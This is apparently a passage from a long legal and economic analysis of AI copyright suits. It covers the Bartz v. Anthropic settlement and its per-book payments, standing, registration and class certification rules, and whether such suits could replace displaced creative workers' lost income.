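The vote was two to one (Faisal, 2026, *US Appeals Court Revives Raw Story's Copyright Case Against OpenAI*). Judge Richard Wesley wrote for the majority. Judge Dennis Jacobs dissented because the publishers would have suffered the same harm if OpenAI had left every byline in place. His objection has some force, because the majority found the injury in the copying, which the publishers had not sued over, and did not decide whether losing a byline is itself an injury. But a plaintiff needs only a plausible injury to get into court, and the publishers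 allege that OpenAI removed the bylines by making the copies.

If a judge found 10,000 violations, one for each article, even the minimum award would be $25 million. But the publishers must first prove that OpenAI removed the credits intentionally and had reason to know that this would help or hide an infringement. A ruling that training is fair use could defeat their claim, because there might be no infringement to help or hide. In *Kadrey*, two days after ruling that Meta's training was fair use, Judge Chhabria relied on this ground to reject the authors' claim that Meta had stripped copyright management information from their books.

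Visual artists have had little success with the theory so far. In August 2026 a California judge dismissed a 3D artist's proposed class action accusing Meta of removing copyright management information (CMI) from art used in training, but let the artist try again, according to Law360's *Meta Staves Off 3D Artist's AI Training Suit, For Now*. An illustrator's signature might also remain in the drawing, because a developer that strips text from a web page does not necessarily alter the images.

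Programmers outside the GitHub case can still sue on the input theory, which the Ninth Circuit left undecided. They would need evidence of how an AI developer processed their files, but many coding datasets keep the notices at the top of each file. They also have to sue within three years, which may already rule out claims over the datasets behind the first version of Copilot.

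## Who is entitled to sue, and which displaced workers are not

Suppose the programmer who published the address sorter loses his job to a coding assistant. He may have a claim over the 40 lines he wrote at home, but almost certainly not over the ten years of code he wrote at work, even if an AI developer trained on every line, because his employer owns that code.

Losing work to AI is not an element of a copyright claim. To sue in the United States over copying for training, a displaced worker must:

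1. have made something that copyright protects;
2. still own the copyright, or have sold it in return for royalties;
3. have registered it, if it is an American work;
4. prove that the developer copied it;
5. sue within three years.

Most people who write, draw or program for a salary fail at the second step.

### Work made for hire

The Copyright Act treats an employer as the author of whatever employees create within the scope of their jobs. A staff programmer, a salaried artist at a games studio and a newspaper reporter therefore don't own the copyright in their daily work unless they and their employer have signed an agreement saying they do. Disney and Universal can sue Midjourney over Bart Simpson, but the salaried animators who draw him can't. Our programmer owns the copyright in the address sorter because he wrote it in his own time and it was unrelated to his job, although some employment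 contracts give the employer rights to side projects too.

It isn't always obvious who is an employee. In *CCNV v. Reid* (1989), a charity for homeless people commissioned a sculpture from James Earl Reid and told him in some detail what it wanted. The Supreme Court held that he was an independent contractor. He used his own tools in his own studio, worked for the charity for only a short time and received no employee benefits.

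A freelancer's work can also be made for hire, but only if both sides sign a written agreement and the work falls into one of nine categories. These include contributions to magazines and other collective works, parts of films, translations, and illustrations that accompany another author's text. Novels and computer programs are not on the list. A freelancer can still assign the copyright in a program to the client in writing, as many standard contracts require.

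US Bureau of Labor Statistics estimates give a rough idea of how many people these rules affect. In recent years, the bureau has counted more than half of writers and authors as self-employed, compared with about a fifth of graphic designers and a few percent of software developers. The estimates cover jobs rather than copyrighted works, and a self-employed writer may have signed away her rights. Still, they suggest that many authors but very few programmers could bring copyright suits, at least over the work they are paid to do.

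### Authors who have sold their rights

A novelist with a traditional publisher usually grants it the exclusive right to publish her book in return for royalties. The publisher then legally owns that right, but she remains its "beneficial" owner, so either can sue. If she had sold all her rights for a flat fee, she would normally have no claim.

A right to royalties does not let someone sue for infringement if they never owned the copyright. In 2003 the Ninth Circuit held that a composer who had written music for the television series *Remington Steele* as work made for hire could not sue over it, although his contract entitled him to royalties.

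Even the lead plaintiff in *Bartz v. Anthropic* had trouble with ownership. Andrea Bartz and Kirk Wallace Johnson had transferred their rights to companies they used for their writing businesses, and Johnson had written *The Feather Thief* as work made for hire for his own company. Judge Alsup ruled in the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Class Certification* (2025) that neither writer could represent other authors, but that their companies could. The case continued because the companies were already plaintiffs. A freelancer who has assigned the rights in her drawings to a client has no company of her own that can sue in her place.

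### Registration and time limits

Copyright begins as soon as an author writes or draws the work, but section 411 of the Copyright Act requires owners of American works to register them before suing for infringement. Since a 2019 Supreme Court decision, owners have generally had to wait for the Copyright Office to accept or refuse their application before they can sue.

An owner can register after the copying and then sue, but under section 412 she can recover legal fees and statutory damages, the sums set by law for each infringed work, only if she registered before the infringement began or within three months of publication. Otherwise she has to prove her actual loss or the developer's profits from the copying. Alsup thought one piece of evidence for the loss might be what Anthropic later paid for a print copy of the same book, and few lawyers would take a case for that amount.

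Writer Beware's *The Anthropic Class Action Settlement*, a post on a watchdog blog for authors, describes registration as a precondition for defending copyright in an American court, which is true of American works but not of most foreign ones, because section 411 doesn't cover them. An Italian novelist can sue in California without registering, though section 412 still denies her statutory damages.

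Section 507(b) sets the three-year limit. Most appeals courts count from when the owner discovered the infringement or reasonably should have. In 2024 the Supreme Court held that an owner who sues in time under this discovery rule can also recover for copying that happened more than three years before the suit, but it only assumed that the rule was correct.

When developers keep their datasets secret, the date on which a copyright holder discovers the copying matters a great deal. The *Bartz* plaintiffs sued on 19 August 2024, more than three years after Anthropic downloaded its LibGen files in June 2021, so a three-year limit that began with the download would already have expired. A novelist who first learned of that download from Alsup's ruling in June 2025 might have until June 2028 to sue, unless a judge decides that she should have found out sooner.

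### How Alsup certified a class

A claim over one novel is seldom worth the cost of a lawsuit, so most authors depend on a class action, in which a few plaintiffs sue for everyone with the same claim. A judge must first certify the class under Rule 23 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure. The class must have too many members to sue together in an ordinary suit, and they must share legal or factual questions. The representatives must have typical claims and no serious conflict with the other members. Because this class seeks damages, the shared questions must also outweigh the individual ones, and a class action must be better than separate suits.

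Anthropic argued that working out which books it had downloaded and who owned each one would take millions of separate inquiries. It did not dispute that the class was large or that the plaintiffs' claims were typical.

The answer came largely from the pirates' own records. Along with the LibGen books, Anthropic's co-founder had downloaded a catalogue that gave each file's title, author, publisher, ISBN (the standard number for a published edition) and hash (a short code calculated from the file's contents). Repeating the calculation on Anthropic's copy would show whether it was the file in the catalogue. The ISBN could then lead to the copyright registration, which names the author and the owner at the time of registration. The Pirate Library Mirror had a similar catalogue.

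The files in Books3 were identified only by name, and some names were as unhelpful as "math". Of these files, 1,284 were empty and 3,750 held only part of a book. Judge Alsup refused to certify a class for Books3, largely because its compiler had kept poor records, so an author whose novel was only in that collection had no class action. He also refused to certify a class for the books Anthropic had bought and scanned, since he had already found the scanning and training to be fair use.

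Authors Alliance's *Bartz v. Anthropic* (2025) criticises the order for glossing over how hard it is to establish who owns a book. Alsup expected few disputes because authors and publishers do business together and would settle their differences. By April 2026, claimants had come forward for 91.3 per cent of the listed works. This gives his prediction some support, though a claim on a book does not prove that its owners agree.

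### From seven million files to 482,460 books

Alsup limited the class to books with an ISBN or an ASIN, Amazon's equivalent, which many self-published books have instead. The owner also had to have registered the book within five years of publication, and either before Anthropic downloaded it or within three months of publication. The five-year limit allowed the court to presume the facts on each registration certificate were true. The other timing requirement follows section 412 and ensured that every member could claim statutory damages.

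Suppose our romance novelist published five books herself and owns all the rights, and that Anthropic downloaded all five in early July 2022.

| First published | Registered | Meets the tests? |
|---|---|---|
| March 2012 | June 2018 | No, more than five years after publication |
| March 2016 | May 2016 | Yes |
| March 2019 | September 2022 | No, after the download |
| June 2020 | Never | No |
| May 2022 | Late July 2022 | Yes, within three months of publication |

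Anthropic copied all five books in the same way, but she could claim for only two, and those two also had to appear on a list that the plaintiffs' lawyers compiled. The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Memorandum Opinion on Preliminary Approval of Class Action Settlement* (2025) made that list final, so a book missing from it was outside the class even if it met every other test.

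The final list had 482,460 works, about 7 per cent of the seven million files. According to Writer Beware, about 40 per cent of the files were duplicates. If so, the list covered about one in nine of the roughly 4.2 million that remained. Some of the rest were corrupted or empty, and some owners had registered too late, but millions of works were not registered.

Many authors had relied on their publishers to register their copyrights. Writer Beware's *Bartz v. Anthropic Settlement* reports that some publishers never did, even where the contract required it. Six of its author's nine novels were on the settlement list, two had never been in LibGen, and one was missing because her publisher had failed to register it. She could not fix this by registering the book herself, because the downloads had already happened.

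Authors and publishers outside the list objected. Eight Italian publishers, including Garzanti and Longanesi, were among those who asked for a wider class. Others complained about the registration rule or about group registrations, in which one filing covers several works. In July 2026 Judge Araceli Martínez-Olguín of the US District Court for the Northern District of California, who had taken over when Alsup retired, rejected all the objections in her *Order Granting Final Approval of Class Action Settlement* (2026). People outside a class have no standing to object to its settlement, and she noted that this one did not affect their claims.

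Her answer is legally sound, but it offers little to a writer with one unregistered book, who would have to sue alone and without statutory damages. Authors Alliance's *Bartz v. Anthropic Settlement Receives Final Approval* mentions two separate suits already under way, brought by the journalist John Carreyrou and the publisher of *Chicken Soup for the Soul*, neither of whom is typical. Carreyrou and several other writers tried to save effort by suing six AI companies together. Law360's *Anthropic, Other Tech Giants Get Authors' Copyright Suit Split* reports that a judge made them bring separate cases.

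The settlement bound owners of listed books unless they opted out by 9 February 2026. Owners who stayed in kept any claims over Claude's outputs and Anthropic's later conduct. Donald Passman, an entertainment lawyer in Beverly Hills, tried to opt out on 30 June. Judge Martínez-Olguín refused because the administrator had sent him three notices. She did excuse a Spanish-speaking author in Mexico who had suffered a stroke and said she had received no translation.

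### Why other classes are harder to certify

Without a catalogue like LibGen's, plaintiffs may not be able to say whose works a developer used. Authors and illustrators have been trying since 2023 to sue Google as a class over the training of its AI models. Judge Eumi Lee rejected their first class definition as "fail-safe", because a person would belong to the class only if their claim succeeded. ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Judge Lee strikes fail safe class allegations v Google in AI lawsuit* (2025) reports that she suggested defining the class as everyone in the United States who owned a US copyright in a work that Google had used for training.

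That fixed the wording but left the practical difficulty. At a hearing in February 2026, Google's lawyer said the company kept no list of the individual works in Gemini's training data and asked, "How do we know what works are covered?" The plaintiffs' lawyer found this hard to believe and wanted more evidence from Google, according to Courthouse News Service's *Authors, illustrators push for copyright owner class in case against Google AI* (2026). If a judge accepts Google's argument, a developer could protect itself from class actions by keeping poor records.

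Google also relies on the broad licences people accept when they upload material to its services. Bloomberg Law's *Google's Vast Copyright Licenses Could Complicate AI Class Suit* (2026) identifies these licences as an obstacle to class certification. Two people with similar drawings might have agreed to different terms, and one might have agreed to none. Google told Lee that questions about who had agreed to what needed individual answers. She said reading its licence language had "set me on my heels".

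The judge had not ruled by 19 October 2026, according to PayAuthors' *Both Google and the authors' and artists' lead counsel oppose textbook authors'* (2026). By then seven textbook authors had asked to lead a subclass of their own. Google opposed the request, arguing that their points about textbooks showed why ownership, licensing and damages had to be proved for each work.

Pictures are harder to identify than books because they have no equivalent of an ISBN, and the same drawing may appear on dozens of websites, cropped or without a signature. In *Andersen v. Stability AI*, the artists' suit over image generators, the judge has postponed the class certification hearing to 29 September 2027, more than four and a half years after the artists sued, according to PayAuthors' *Judge Orrick pushes the class certification and summary judgment hearing* (2026). In a dispute about advertisements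 rather than training, another California judge said she was inclined not to certify a class of artists against Meta because she doubted that their claims were similar enough, according to Law360's *Meta Nears Beating Cert. Bid By Artist Suing Over IP In Ads*.

Recorded songs have standard identifying numbers, but each involves at least two copyrights, one in the composition and one in the recording, and several writers may share the composition copyright. Ownership of code seems even harder to trace. A popular open-source project can have hundreds of contributors, some writing for their employers, and other projects copy its files. Few of the owners have registered any copyrights.

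### The illustrator and the translator

Our freelance illustrator owns her book covers unless she has signed them away. A publisher's registration for the novel may not cover her picture, so she may need to register it herself. A defendant will look for flaws in her right to sue. In the Google case, two cartoonists who earn a living from their own drawings had to defend theirs. Google said that Hope Larson did not own the cover of her graphic novel *Chiggers*, and that she had admitted in her deposition that another title was work made for hire. It said Sarah Andersen had published her work on Twitter before registering it, and had also uploaded illustrations to Google.

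A literary translator who had permission to translate a Korean novel owns the copyright in her English version unless she has given up her rights. Publishers can commission translations as work made for hire, and she has no claim if she signed such a contract. If she kept the copyright and licensed it for royalties, she has a claim, but she still needs a registration that covers her translation, because the author's registration of the original does not. Judge Alsup treated the Czech and Italian translation rights in one plaintiff's books separately from the English text.

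Even a translator whose copyright registration is in order can sue only over the translations that a developer copied. She may have lost her regular income from translating manuals and marketing brochures, but her clients probably own the copyright in those translations.

### Voice actors and the right to a voice

Copyright protects a recording of someone speaking, but not the voice itself. The producer of an audiobook or advertisement usually owns the recording. Section 114 of the Copyright Act also allows anyone to make a new recording that imitates the sounds of an old one. A voice actor may therefore have to rely on state laws that protect a person's identity.

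Paul Lehrman and Linnea Sage tested both approaches in *Lehrman v. Lovo*. People working for Lovo, a text-to-speech company, had hired them through the freelance website Fiverr to record scripts. According to the complaint, Lehrman was told the recordings were for academic research, and Sage was told hers were test scripts for radio advertisements. Lehrman received $1,200 and Sage received $400. Lovo then allegedly sold clones of their voices to its customers under invented names.

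In July 2025 a federal judge in New York dismissed their claim that the clones infringed copyright, because a new recording that imitates a voice does not copy the original recording. He also found that they had described the training in too little detail to support a claim. He let Sage continue with her claim that Lovo had used her actual recordings beyond what she had licensed. He dismissed the trademark claims but allowed claims for breach of contract and deceptive business practices.

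He also let them sue under sections 50 and 51 of New York's Civil Rights Law, which forbid using a living person's voice for advertising or trade without written consent. The actors did not have to be famous or register anything, but they generally had to sue within one year. Other states have different rules. In California, the best-known precedent is a 1988 decision for the singer Bette Midler against Ford, which had hired a soundalike for a commercial. It protects distinctive, widely known voices, so it would help few working narrators.

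These laws fit the injury better than copyright does, because an actor can lose jobs to a copy of her own voice. But they don't help an actor whose clients have switched to a synthetic voice that doesn't resemble any particular person's. If a developer made that voice by blending thousands of recordings, the actor may be unable to show that any part of it is hers.

### Owners who have lost no work

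Many people who have lost no money to AI can still claim. A biology professor on a full salary could be in the *Bartz* class because her textbook was in LibGen. Anthropic argued that academics and researchers who benefited from using Claude had different interests from the plaintiffs. Judge Alsup replied that anyone who wanted to give Anthropic her books could opt out of the class and license them for free.

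Publishers have a claim if they hold the exclusive right to reproduce a book. Cengage and Hachette asked to represent every publisher whose works Google had used for Gemini, according to NISO's *Cengage and Hachette File Motion to Join Class-Action Lawsuit Against Google* (2026). They later withdrew and filed their own case, according to ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *In re Google Generative AI Litigation*. *Google Faces Class Action Over Books Used To Train Gemini* (Southern, 2026) describes publishers' allegations that Google trained on works they had supplied to Google Books, Play Books and Google Scholar.

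Copyright in most modern works lasts for 70 years after the author's death, so heirs can also sue. George Orwell died in 1950, but *1984* remains under copyright in the United States until the end of 2044. Llama 3.1 70B memorised almost all of the novel, so the copyright owner has better evidence of copying than most living novelists do.

An employer can even own the copyright claim to work by people it has replaced. Suppose a magazine lays off its staff illustrators and starts using an image generator. If the generator's developer trained it on drawings the illustrators made on salary, the magazine could sue over the copying, but the illustrators could not.

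## What a successful suit pays, and who receives it

Under section 504 of the Copyright Act, an owner who proves infringement can claim her actual loss plus the infringer's profits from the copying. If she registered the work early enough, she can instead choose statutory damages, which require no proof of loss. The owner of a single book in a pirate library would usually sue only if she had that option.

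### Actual loss, profits and statutory damages

Suppose the romance novelist proves that a developer downloaded one of her books from LibGen. Her actual loss might be the royalty on a single copy. She could also claim the fee for a licence to train on the book, but she would need evidence of what such a licence costs, and the developer owed no fee if its training was fair use.

An author who claims a share of the profits may receive little, even from a developer that takes in billions. She has to prove the revenue connected with the infringement. The developer then has to prove its costs and how much of the profit came from something other than her book, such as its engineers, its computers and everyone else's books. If a court decided that seven million pirated books had together earned a developer $1 billion in profit, and divided the money equally, each book would bring about $143. A developer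 that runs at a loss might owe no profits.

Statutory damages avoid these calculations. The jury, or the judge if neither side wants a jury, picks a figure within a range for each infringed work. The top of the range rises if the infringer acted wilfully, meaning that it knew it was infringing or recklessly ignored the risk. The bottom falls if it had no reason to think it was infringing, though a company that copied a book with a printed copyright notice can rarely rely on this. For the 482,460 books on the *Bartz* settlement list, the range was enormous:

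| Award per work | When it applies | Total for 482,460 works |
|---|---|---|
| $200 | Lowest award for innocent infringement | $96.5 million |
| $750 | Ordinary minimum | $361.8 million |
| $30,000 | Ordinary maximum | $14.5 billion |
| $150,000 | Maximum for wilful infringement | $72.4 billion |

The law allows one award per work, no matter how many times a developer copies it. A developer that takes the same novel from two pirate libraries and copies it fifty more times during training owes one award. A collection of short stories normally counts as a single work.

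The judge can also order the losing side to pay the winner's legal fees. This makes a small claim easier to bring, but an author who loses may have to pay the developer's fees. The judge can also order a developer to stop copying or to destroy infringing copies. Since *eBay v. MercExchange*, a 2006 Supreme Court decision in a patent case, owners have had to show that money alone would not repair the harm before they can get an order to stop. Neither order pays the novelist directly, but a developer may pay a good deal to avoid one.

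### Why both sides settled

In July 2025 three writers suing Anthropic came to represent the owners of nearly half a million books. Wolters Kluwer's *The Bartz v. Anthropic Settlement* puts the company's theoretical liability above $70 billion, with a trial due that December. Even a 5 per cent chance of the maximum award has an expected cost of $3.6 billion, more than twice what Anthropic agreed to pay. Losing defendants also usually have to post security for the full judgment to delay payment during an appeal.

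The authors also had reasons to settle. Anthropic had asked the Ninth Circuit to undo the class certification, and both sides had finished their written arguments. If the court had agreed, most of the class could not have afforded to sue. At trial, the authors might have lost. If they had won and the jury had chosen $750 a book, which Alsup called the most common award in copyright cases, they would have shared $362 million before legal costs.

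Some class members objected that the $1.5 billion settlement was too small, since Anthropic could have owed $150,000 a book for deliberate infringement. *Court Grants Final Approval of $1.5 Billion Anthropic Copyright Settlement* (2026), a summary by the Authors Guild, the American writers' organisation, explains why Judge Martínez-Olguín rejected the objection. Citing an earlier privacy case, she reasoned that winning billions at trial could itself put the authors' money at risk, because a court might find that the total violated the defendant's right to due process.

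The rule behind that worry comes from a 1919 case about railway fares. The Supreme Court said that a penalty set by statute is unconstitutional if it is "so severe and oppressive as to be wholly disproportioned to the offense", but it upheld awards of $75 to passengers whom the railway had overcharged by 66 cents. Appeals courts have also allowed high awards for small numbers of works. In 2012 the Eighth Circuit upheld $222,000, or $9,250 a song, against Jammie Thomas-Rasset, who had shared 24 songs online.

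Authors can fairly argue that a company should not get a discount for pirating in bulk. Congress set the range partly to deter deliberate infringement, and the statute prescribes multiplying the award by the number of works. But the total grows with each added work, while the evidence of harm to each book stays thin. A judge who would accept $9,250 for a song might well refuse to bankrupt a company over books it could have bought for a few dollars each. The Authors Guild, which had every reason to want a higher figure, told its members that courts rarely award the maximum, especially when many works are involved.

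Record companies won a $1 billion verdict against Cox, or nearly $100,000 for each of about 10,000 works, but lost all of it on appeal. Anthropic agreed to pay about $3,109 for every listed book, before deductions. That is about four times the ordinary minimum for statutory damages and 2 per cent of the maximum.

### From $1.5 billion to a payment per book

The authors sued on 19 August 2024 and settled a year later. Under the *Class Action Settlement Agreement* (2025), filed on 5 September 2025, Anthropic agreed to make two payments of $300 million and two of $450 million, with interest on the $450 million payments. Anthropic cannot recover any money that owners fail to claim.

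Under this last term, each claimant can receive a very large payment if few people file. The Authors Guild puts the usual claim rate in class actions at around 10 per cent. At that rate, each *Bartz* claim would have been worth nearly $29,000. But the administrator wrote to almost 595,000 possible claimants, and by April 2026 owners had claimed 440,490 works, or 91.3 per cent of the list. The final count was 449,731 works, according to the *Status Report* (2026) that Class Counsel, the authors' lawyers, filed that September.

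The lawyers first asked for $300 million, a fifth of the fund, and later reduced the request to $187.5 million. Martínez-Olguín thought even the lower sum would be a windfall, according to her final approval order for the US District Court for the Northern District of California. She valued the time they had spent and expected to spend at $27.1 million, based on about 34,400 hours at hourly rates between $550 and $2,250. She multiplied this by 3.75 to reward the result and the risk they had taken, and awarded $101,561,111, about 6.8 per cent of the fund. The reduction from $187.5 million leaves about $191 more for each claimed book. She also awarded the three class representatives $15,000 each instead of the $50,000 each had requested.

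She accepted an estimate of about $15 million for administration. Subtracting that and the lawyers' fees from $1.5 billion leaves about $1.383 billion, or $3,140 for each of the 440,490 works claimed by April. An author who splits the money evenly with a publisher would get $1,570.

More owners filed claims after April, but interest on the fund has roughly offset the added claims. The table shows where the money goes in the two rounds of payment. The first column comes from the status report, and the second is an estimate that excludes interest on the last $450 million.

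| | First round | Last round |
|---|---|---|
| Paid in by Anthropic, with interest in the first round | $1,083.0 million | $450.0 million |
| Lawyers' fees | $71.1 million | $30.5 million |
| Expenses and awards to the three representatives | $2.7 million | None |
| Reserve for administration and other costs | $18.2 million | None |
| Left for owners | $991.0 million | $419.5 million |
| Per claimed work | $2,203.56 | About $933 |

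The two rounds of payments total about $3,136 a work, or $1,568 for an author who receives half. *Bartz Class Counsels says payouts on or before Nov. 15* (ChatGPT Is Eating the World, 2026) also estimated the second payment at about $930. Both payments could rise slightly, because any unspent reserve should go back to the owners.

The court gave final approval on 20 July 2026. No class member appealed in time. Two groups of lawyers whom the judge had left out of the fee award did appeal, but their appeals concern only fees and don't delay the authors' payments. By 19 August, two years after the suit began, Anthropic had paid the first three instalments.

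The authors' lawyers originally promised the first payments by 15 November, but later told the court to expect them in the week of 23 November, as PayAuthors reported in October. EconoTimes' *Bloomsbury Reports £7.2 Million First Receipt From Anthropic Settlement* (2026) reported on 7 December that Bloomsbury, a British publisher, had received its first payment.

Anthropic had until 25 September 2027 to make its last payment, but the agreement requires it to pay within 30 days of closing if it raises at least $10 billion by selling shares to the public. Anthropic (2026) announced that its public offering had closed on 20 November, with 1.127 billion shares sold at $83 each. The last $450 million is therefore due by 20 December 2026, and the second round of payments can follow once it arrives. The whole settlement equals 1.6 per cent of the roughly $93.5 billion that investors paid for the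 shares.

### Authors, publishers and disputed claims

The fund pays the same amount for every claimed book, regardless of sales, and the book's owners divide it. For most trade books, according to the Authors Guild, the author and publisher each get half if they chose the default when they filed their claims. Otherwise, their publishing contract sets the split. Educational works have no default, so the contract always sets the split. If a textbook author's contract gave her 15 per cent of such income, she would receive about $470.

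An author who published the book herself, or whose publisher no longer holds an exclusive licence, doesn't share the payment with a publisher. Our novelist had two self-published books that met the registration tests. If both were on the list and she claimed them, she would receive about $6,270. A writer with two equivalent books at a traditional publisher would receive half that under the default split. The illustrator who drew the covers would receive nothing for her rights in the drawings, because the class included only people with rights in the books themselves.

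Writer Beware's *Anthropic Settlement Update* (2026) records that many authors were angry that publishers would take half. Whether half is fair depends on what the payment is for. If it replaces the sale of a copy, the author is doing well, because her royalty on a printed book is often around a tenth of the price. If it replaces a fee for an unusual use of her writing, half looks less generous, since authors commonly keep most of the money from film rights. Alsup's ruling fits the sale of a copy better, because he objected that each pirated copy replaced one Anthropic could have bought.

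Publishers also benefit from having so many titles. Writer Beware gives the example of Bloomsbury, whose 14,087 titles could bring it about $21 million. Its first receipt was £7.2 million (about $9.3 million), which is 60 per cent of what it would have received if it had been paid half the first instalment on every title. The shortfall may come from titles that are in dispute, went unclaimed, or have contracts that give Bloomsbury less than half.

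Those disputes occupied much of the autumn. The Authors Guild's *Important Information Regarding Anthropic Copyright Settlement Claim Notices* (2026) explains that in early September the administrator sent each claimant a summary of who else had claimed each title and what share they wanted. Claimants had 30 days to object and could change their requested shares on a website, but the website did not always work as they expected. *Anthropic Settlement* (Powers, 2026) describes how Powers wrote to the administrator on 1 October because seven of her works were still marked as disputed, although she and her publisher agreed on the division and had both said so.

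On 13 November, the administrator sent notices to people with at least one work ready for payment, giving them a week to dispute how the money would be divided. According to the Anthropic Copyright Settlement Website, any work still in dispute would miss the first round of payments and wait for a later one. If the owners can't agree, a special master, who is a neutral court-appointed lawyer, makes the final decision. Two class members had objected that this arrangement excluded authors' agents and that the special master would favour publishers, but Martínez-Olguín found no conflict of interest.

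A disputed claim delays payment but does not reduce the fund, so an author with a good case loses little except time. The delay matters to someone who has lost work and needs the money now.

### What the authors gave up

In return for the money, the owners of listed books gave up their claims against Anthropic for copying up to 25 August 2025. These include claims over downloading, scanning and keeping the books, uploading them to other BitTorrent users, and training models on them. Alsup had already ruled for Anthropic on training, and the settlement ended the authors' chance to appeal that ruling for the listed works.

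Under the *Bartz* settlement, owners kept all claims over Claude's outputs, including past ones, and over Anthropic's conduct after the settlement's cutoff date. Anthropic did not get a licence to train on the books in future. In 2011, a judge rejected an earlier settlement over Google's book scanning, partly because it would have released future claims for far less money per book. The narrower release in *Bartz* avoids that defect. It protects only Anthropic and its staff, so an author can take the money and still sue Meta or OpenAI over the same novel.

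The claims over Anthropic's future conduct may be worth less than they seem. Anthropic had to destroy the files it took from the two pirate libraries and any copies made from them, but it could keep the books it had bought and scanned. If it trains its next model on those scans, an author can sue, but Anthropic will cite Alsup's ruling that such training is fair use. Some class members had asked for more, including a licensing scheme, credits in Claude's answers and the deletion of Anthropic's models. Martínez-Olguín replied that the settlement could not provide these.

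Many accounts of the case miss Anthropic's declaration in the agreement that neither of the two pirated collections, nor any part of them, was in the training data of any large language model it had released commercially. Associated Press' *Anthropic to pay authors $1.5 billion over pirated books* (2026), for example, says that the company used the pirated copies to train Claude. Alsup had found that Anthropic trained models on some of the books in its library, but those may have been models it never sold. The declaration also does not cover Books3, whose copyright owners were not in the class.

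If the declaration is accurate, the $1.5 billion is a payment for pirating and storing books, and no author received a share of the revenue from Claude. Authors got nothing for training on purchased copies, even if their books greatly improved a commercial model. Everyone with an eligible claim got the same $3,136, including authors whose pirated files were never used.

### Other settlements and the owners who opted out

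Owners of 1,802 works left the *Bartz* settlement to keep their right to sue. At the statutory rates for ordinary and wilful infringement, those works could bring between $1.35 million and $270 million in total. John Carreyrou and the writers who sued with him complained that the class would receive only about 2 per cent of the maximum per book. That percentage is correct, but a writer whose lawyer takes 40 per cent would need an award of about $5,200 to match the settlement's $3,136 if she were certain to win, and about $10,500 if she had an even chance.

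Suing over a single book may be a reasonable risk for a writer with a strong case and a lawyer willing to wait. A jury could easily award more than $10,500 for wilful infringement, and the suit also avoids the constitutional problem of a multi-billion-dollar total. But few law firms will spend years on one book in the hope of $10,500, so this is realistic mainly for well-known writers and for groups who share the cost.

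Outside class actions, even the amount of a settlement can be hard to find, because companies that sue only for themselves can settle in private. The public knows what Anthropic paid because a judge has to approve a class settlement, and the people it would bind have a right to see the terms.

The big record labels, Universal, Sony and Warner, sued two music generators, Suno and Udio, in June 2024 and asked for up to $150,000 per infringed recording. Universal settled with Udio in October 2025, and Warner settled with Udio and then Suno the following month. Universal said its deal included a "compensatory" payment, but the companies did not publish the amounts of the settlements. They combined the settlements with licences for new services, and Udio stopped its users from downloading the songs they made.

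They did not disclose how much of the settlement money would reach recording artists either. The labels own most of the recordings, so the legal claims and the payments belong to them. An artist's share depends on her contract and on whatever the label decides to pay beyond it. If she has not yet earned back her advance, the label may credit her share against it and pay her no cash. A session guitarist who took a flat fee probably has no right to any of the money, even if Suno's model was trained on his playing and now produces the kind of backing tracks he once recorded.

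Some successful plaintiffs have not yet been paid. GEMA won a right to damages from OpenAI in Munich, but OpenAI has appealed. Thomson Reuters won its appeal against Ross before any court had set damages. Ross had stopped operating in 2021, so Thomson Reuters could collect only what is left of the company, even if the award were large.

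## Whether lawsuits could replace lost earnings

An author with one traditionally published book will receive about $1,568 from *Bartz*, roughly what a $50,000 salary pays in eleven days. Copyright suits could replace a displaced worker's earnings only if they paid far more or far more often, and if the money went to people who had lost work.

### The case for living on lawsuits

Hardly anyone argues outright that displaced artists, writers or programmers could live on money from such suits, though many treat copyright as a way to protect jobs. Slater (2025), in *AI Training, the Licensing Mirage, and Effective Alternatives to Support Creative Workers*, calls job protection a core argument in the copyright debate. The law professors Nguyen and Porter come closest to arguing that suits could support workers. They present class actions as a way for a "creative working class", from journalists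 to video game developers, to seek compensation. They expect waves of suits from people trying to protect their livelihoods, but warn that even a class action may fail.

Some plaintiffs need the money. McKernan, one of the three artists who first sued Stability AI, told a reporter in August 2023, "I had rent due yesterday, and I'm $200 short" (Fortune, 2023).

The best argument that lawsuits could provide an income starts with the defendants' wealth. The *Bartz* settlement cost Anthropic an amount equal to 1.6 per cent of what investors paid for its shares in November 2026. The maximum damages of $150,000 for one work would also replace a $50,000 salary for three years. The settlement protects only Anthropic, so an author can sue other companies over the same novel. According to a court notice by Anthropic (2026), the suits by John Carreyrou's group and the publisher of *Chicken Soup for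 the Soul* each name seven defendants besides Anthropic. If all eight companies paid $3,136 for one self-published novel, its author would collect about $25,000.

Copyright holders could also keep bringing new claims over Claude's outputs and Anthropic's later conduct, which *Bartz* left open. Each new act of copying has its own three-year deadline for suing. If every new model infringed, a novelist could sue one company after another for as long as developers kept releasing models.

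Each step of this argument has some legal support, but the amounts are too small to replace most authors' earnings. At the *Bartz* rate, a novelist who wanted $50,000 a year would need a new settlement every year covering 16 of her self-published books, or 32 if she split the money equally with a publisher. Even so, Judge Alsup told the lawyers in *Bartz*, "I don't see how you can get a better deal," according to Class Counsel's *Notice of Motion and Motion for Final Approval of Settlement* (2026). Later plaintiffs may not be able to sue as a class. Chang (2025) argues that the debate over fair use has overshadowed the question of whether courts can certify these suits as damages class actions.

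### What workers have lost so far

Surveys report the largest losses. *The Impact of Generative AI on the Novel* (Collett, 2025), a University of Cambridge report, surveyed 258 published novelists in Britain, and 39 per cent said AI had already reduced their income. The Association of Illustrators, a British trade body, reported the same year that about 32 per cent of the illustrators it surveyed had lost work to AI, losing an average of £9,262 each. In an early 2024 survey by the Society of Authors, a British writers' union, 36 per cent of translators said they had lost work to AI.

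These figures may be too high, because people who have lost work have more reason to answer. An illustrator may also not know whether a client who stopped calling has switched to an image generator or run out of money. But surveys reach freelancers, whose losses never appear in a company's payroll records.

*Who Is AI Replacing?* (Demirci, Hannane and Zhu, 2025) compared posts for writing and coding jobs on freelance platforms with posts for work that AI could not easily do. Within eight months of ChatGPT's release, writing and coding posts had fallen by 21 per cent relative to the others. Posts for image creation fell by 17 per cent after image generators appeared.

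Hui and Reshef (2025), writing for the Brookings Institution, a think tank, found a smaller fall in earnings when they compared freelancers in more and less exposed occupations on one large platform. After new AI tools came out in 2022, the more exposed group's contracts fell by about 2 per cent and its earnings by about 5 per cent. A record of good work did not protect freelancers from these losses. The two studies measure different things, since a freelancer can find other work when posts in her field disappear. Both capture the effect of early tools.

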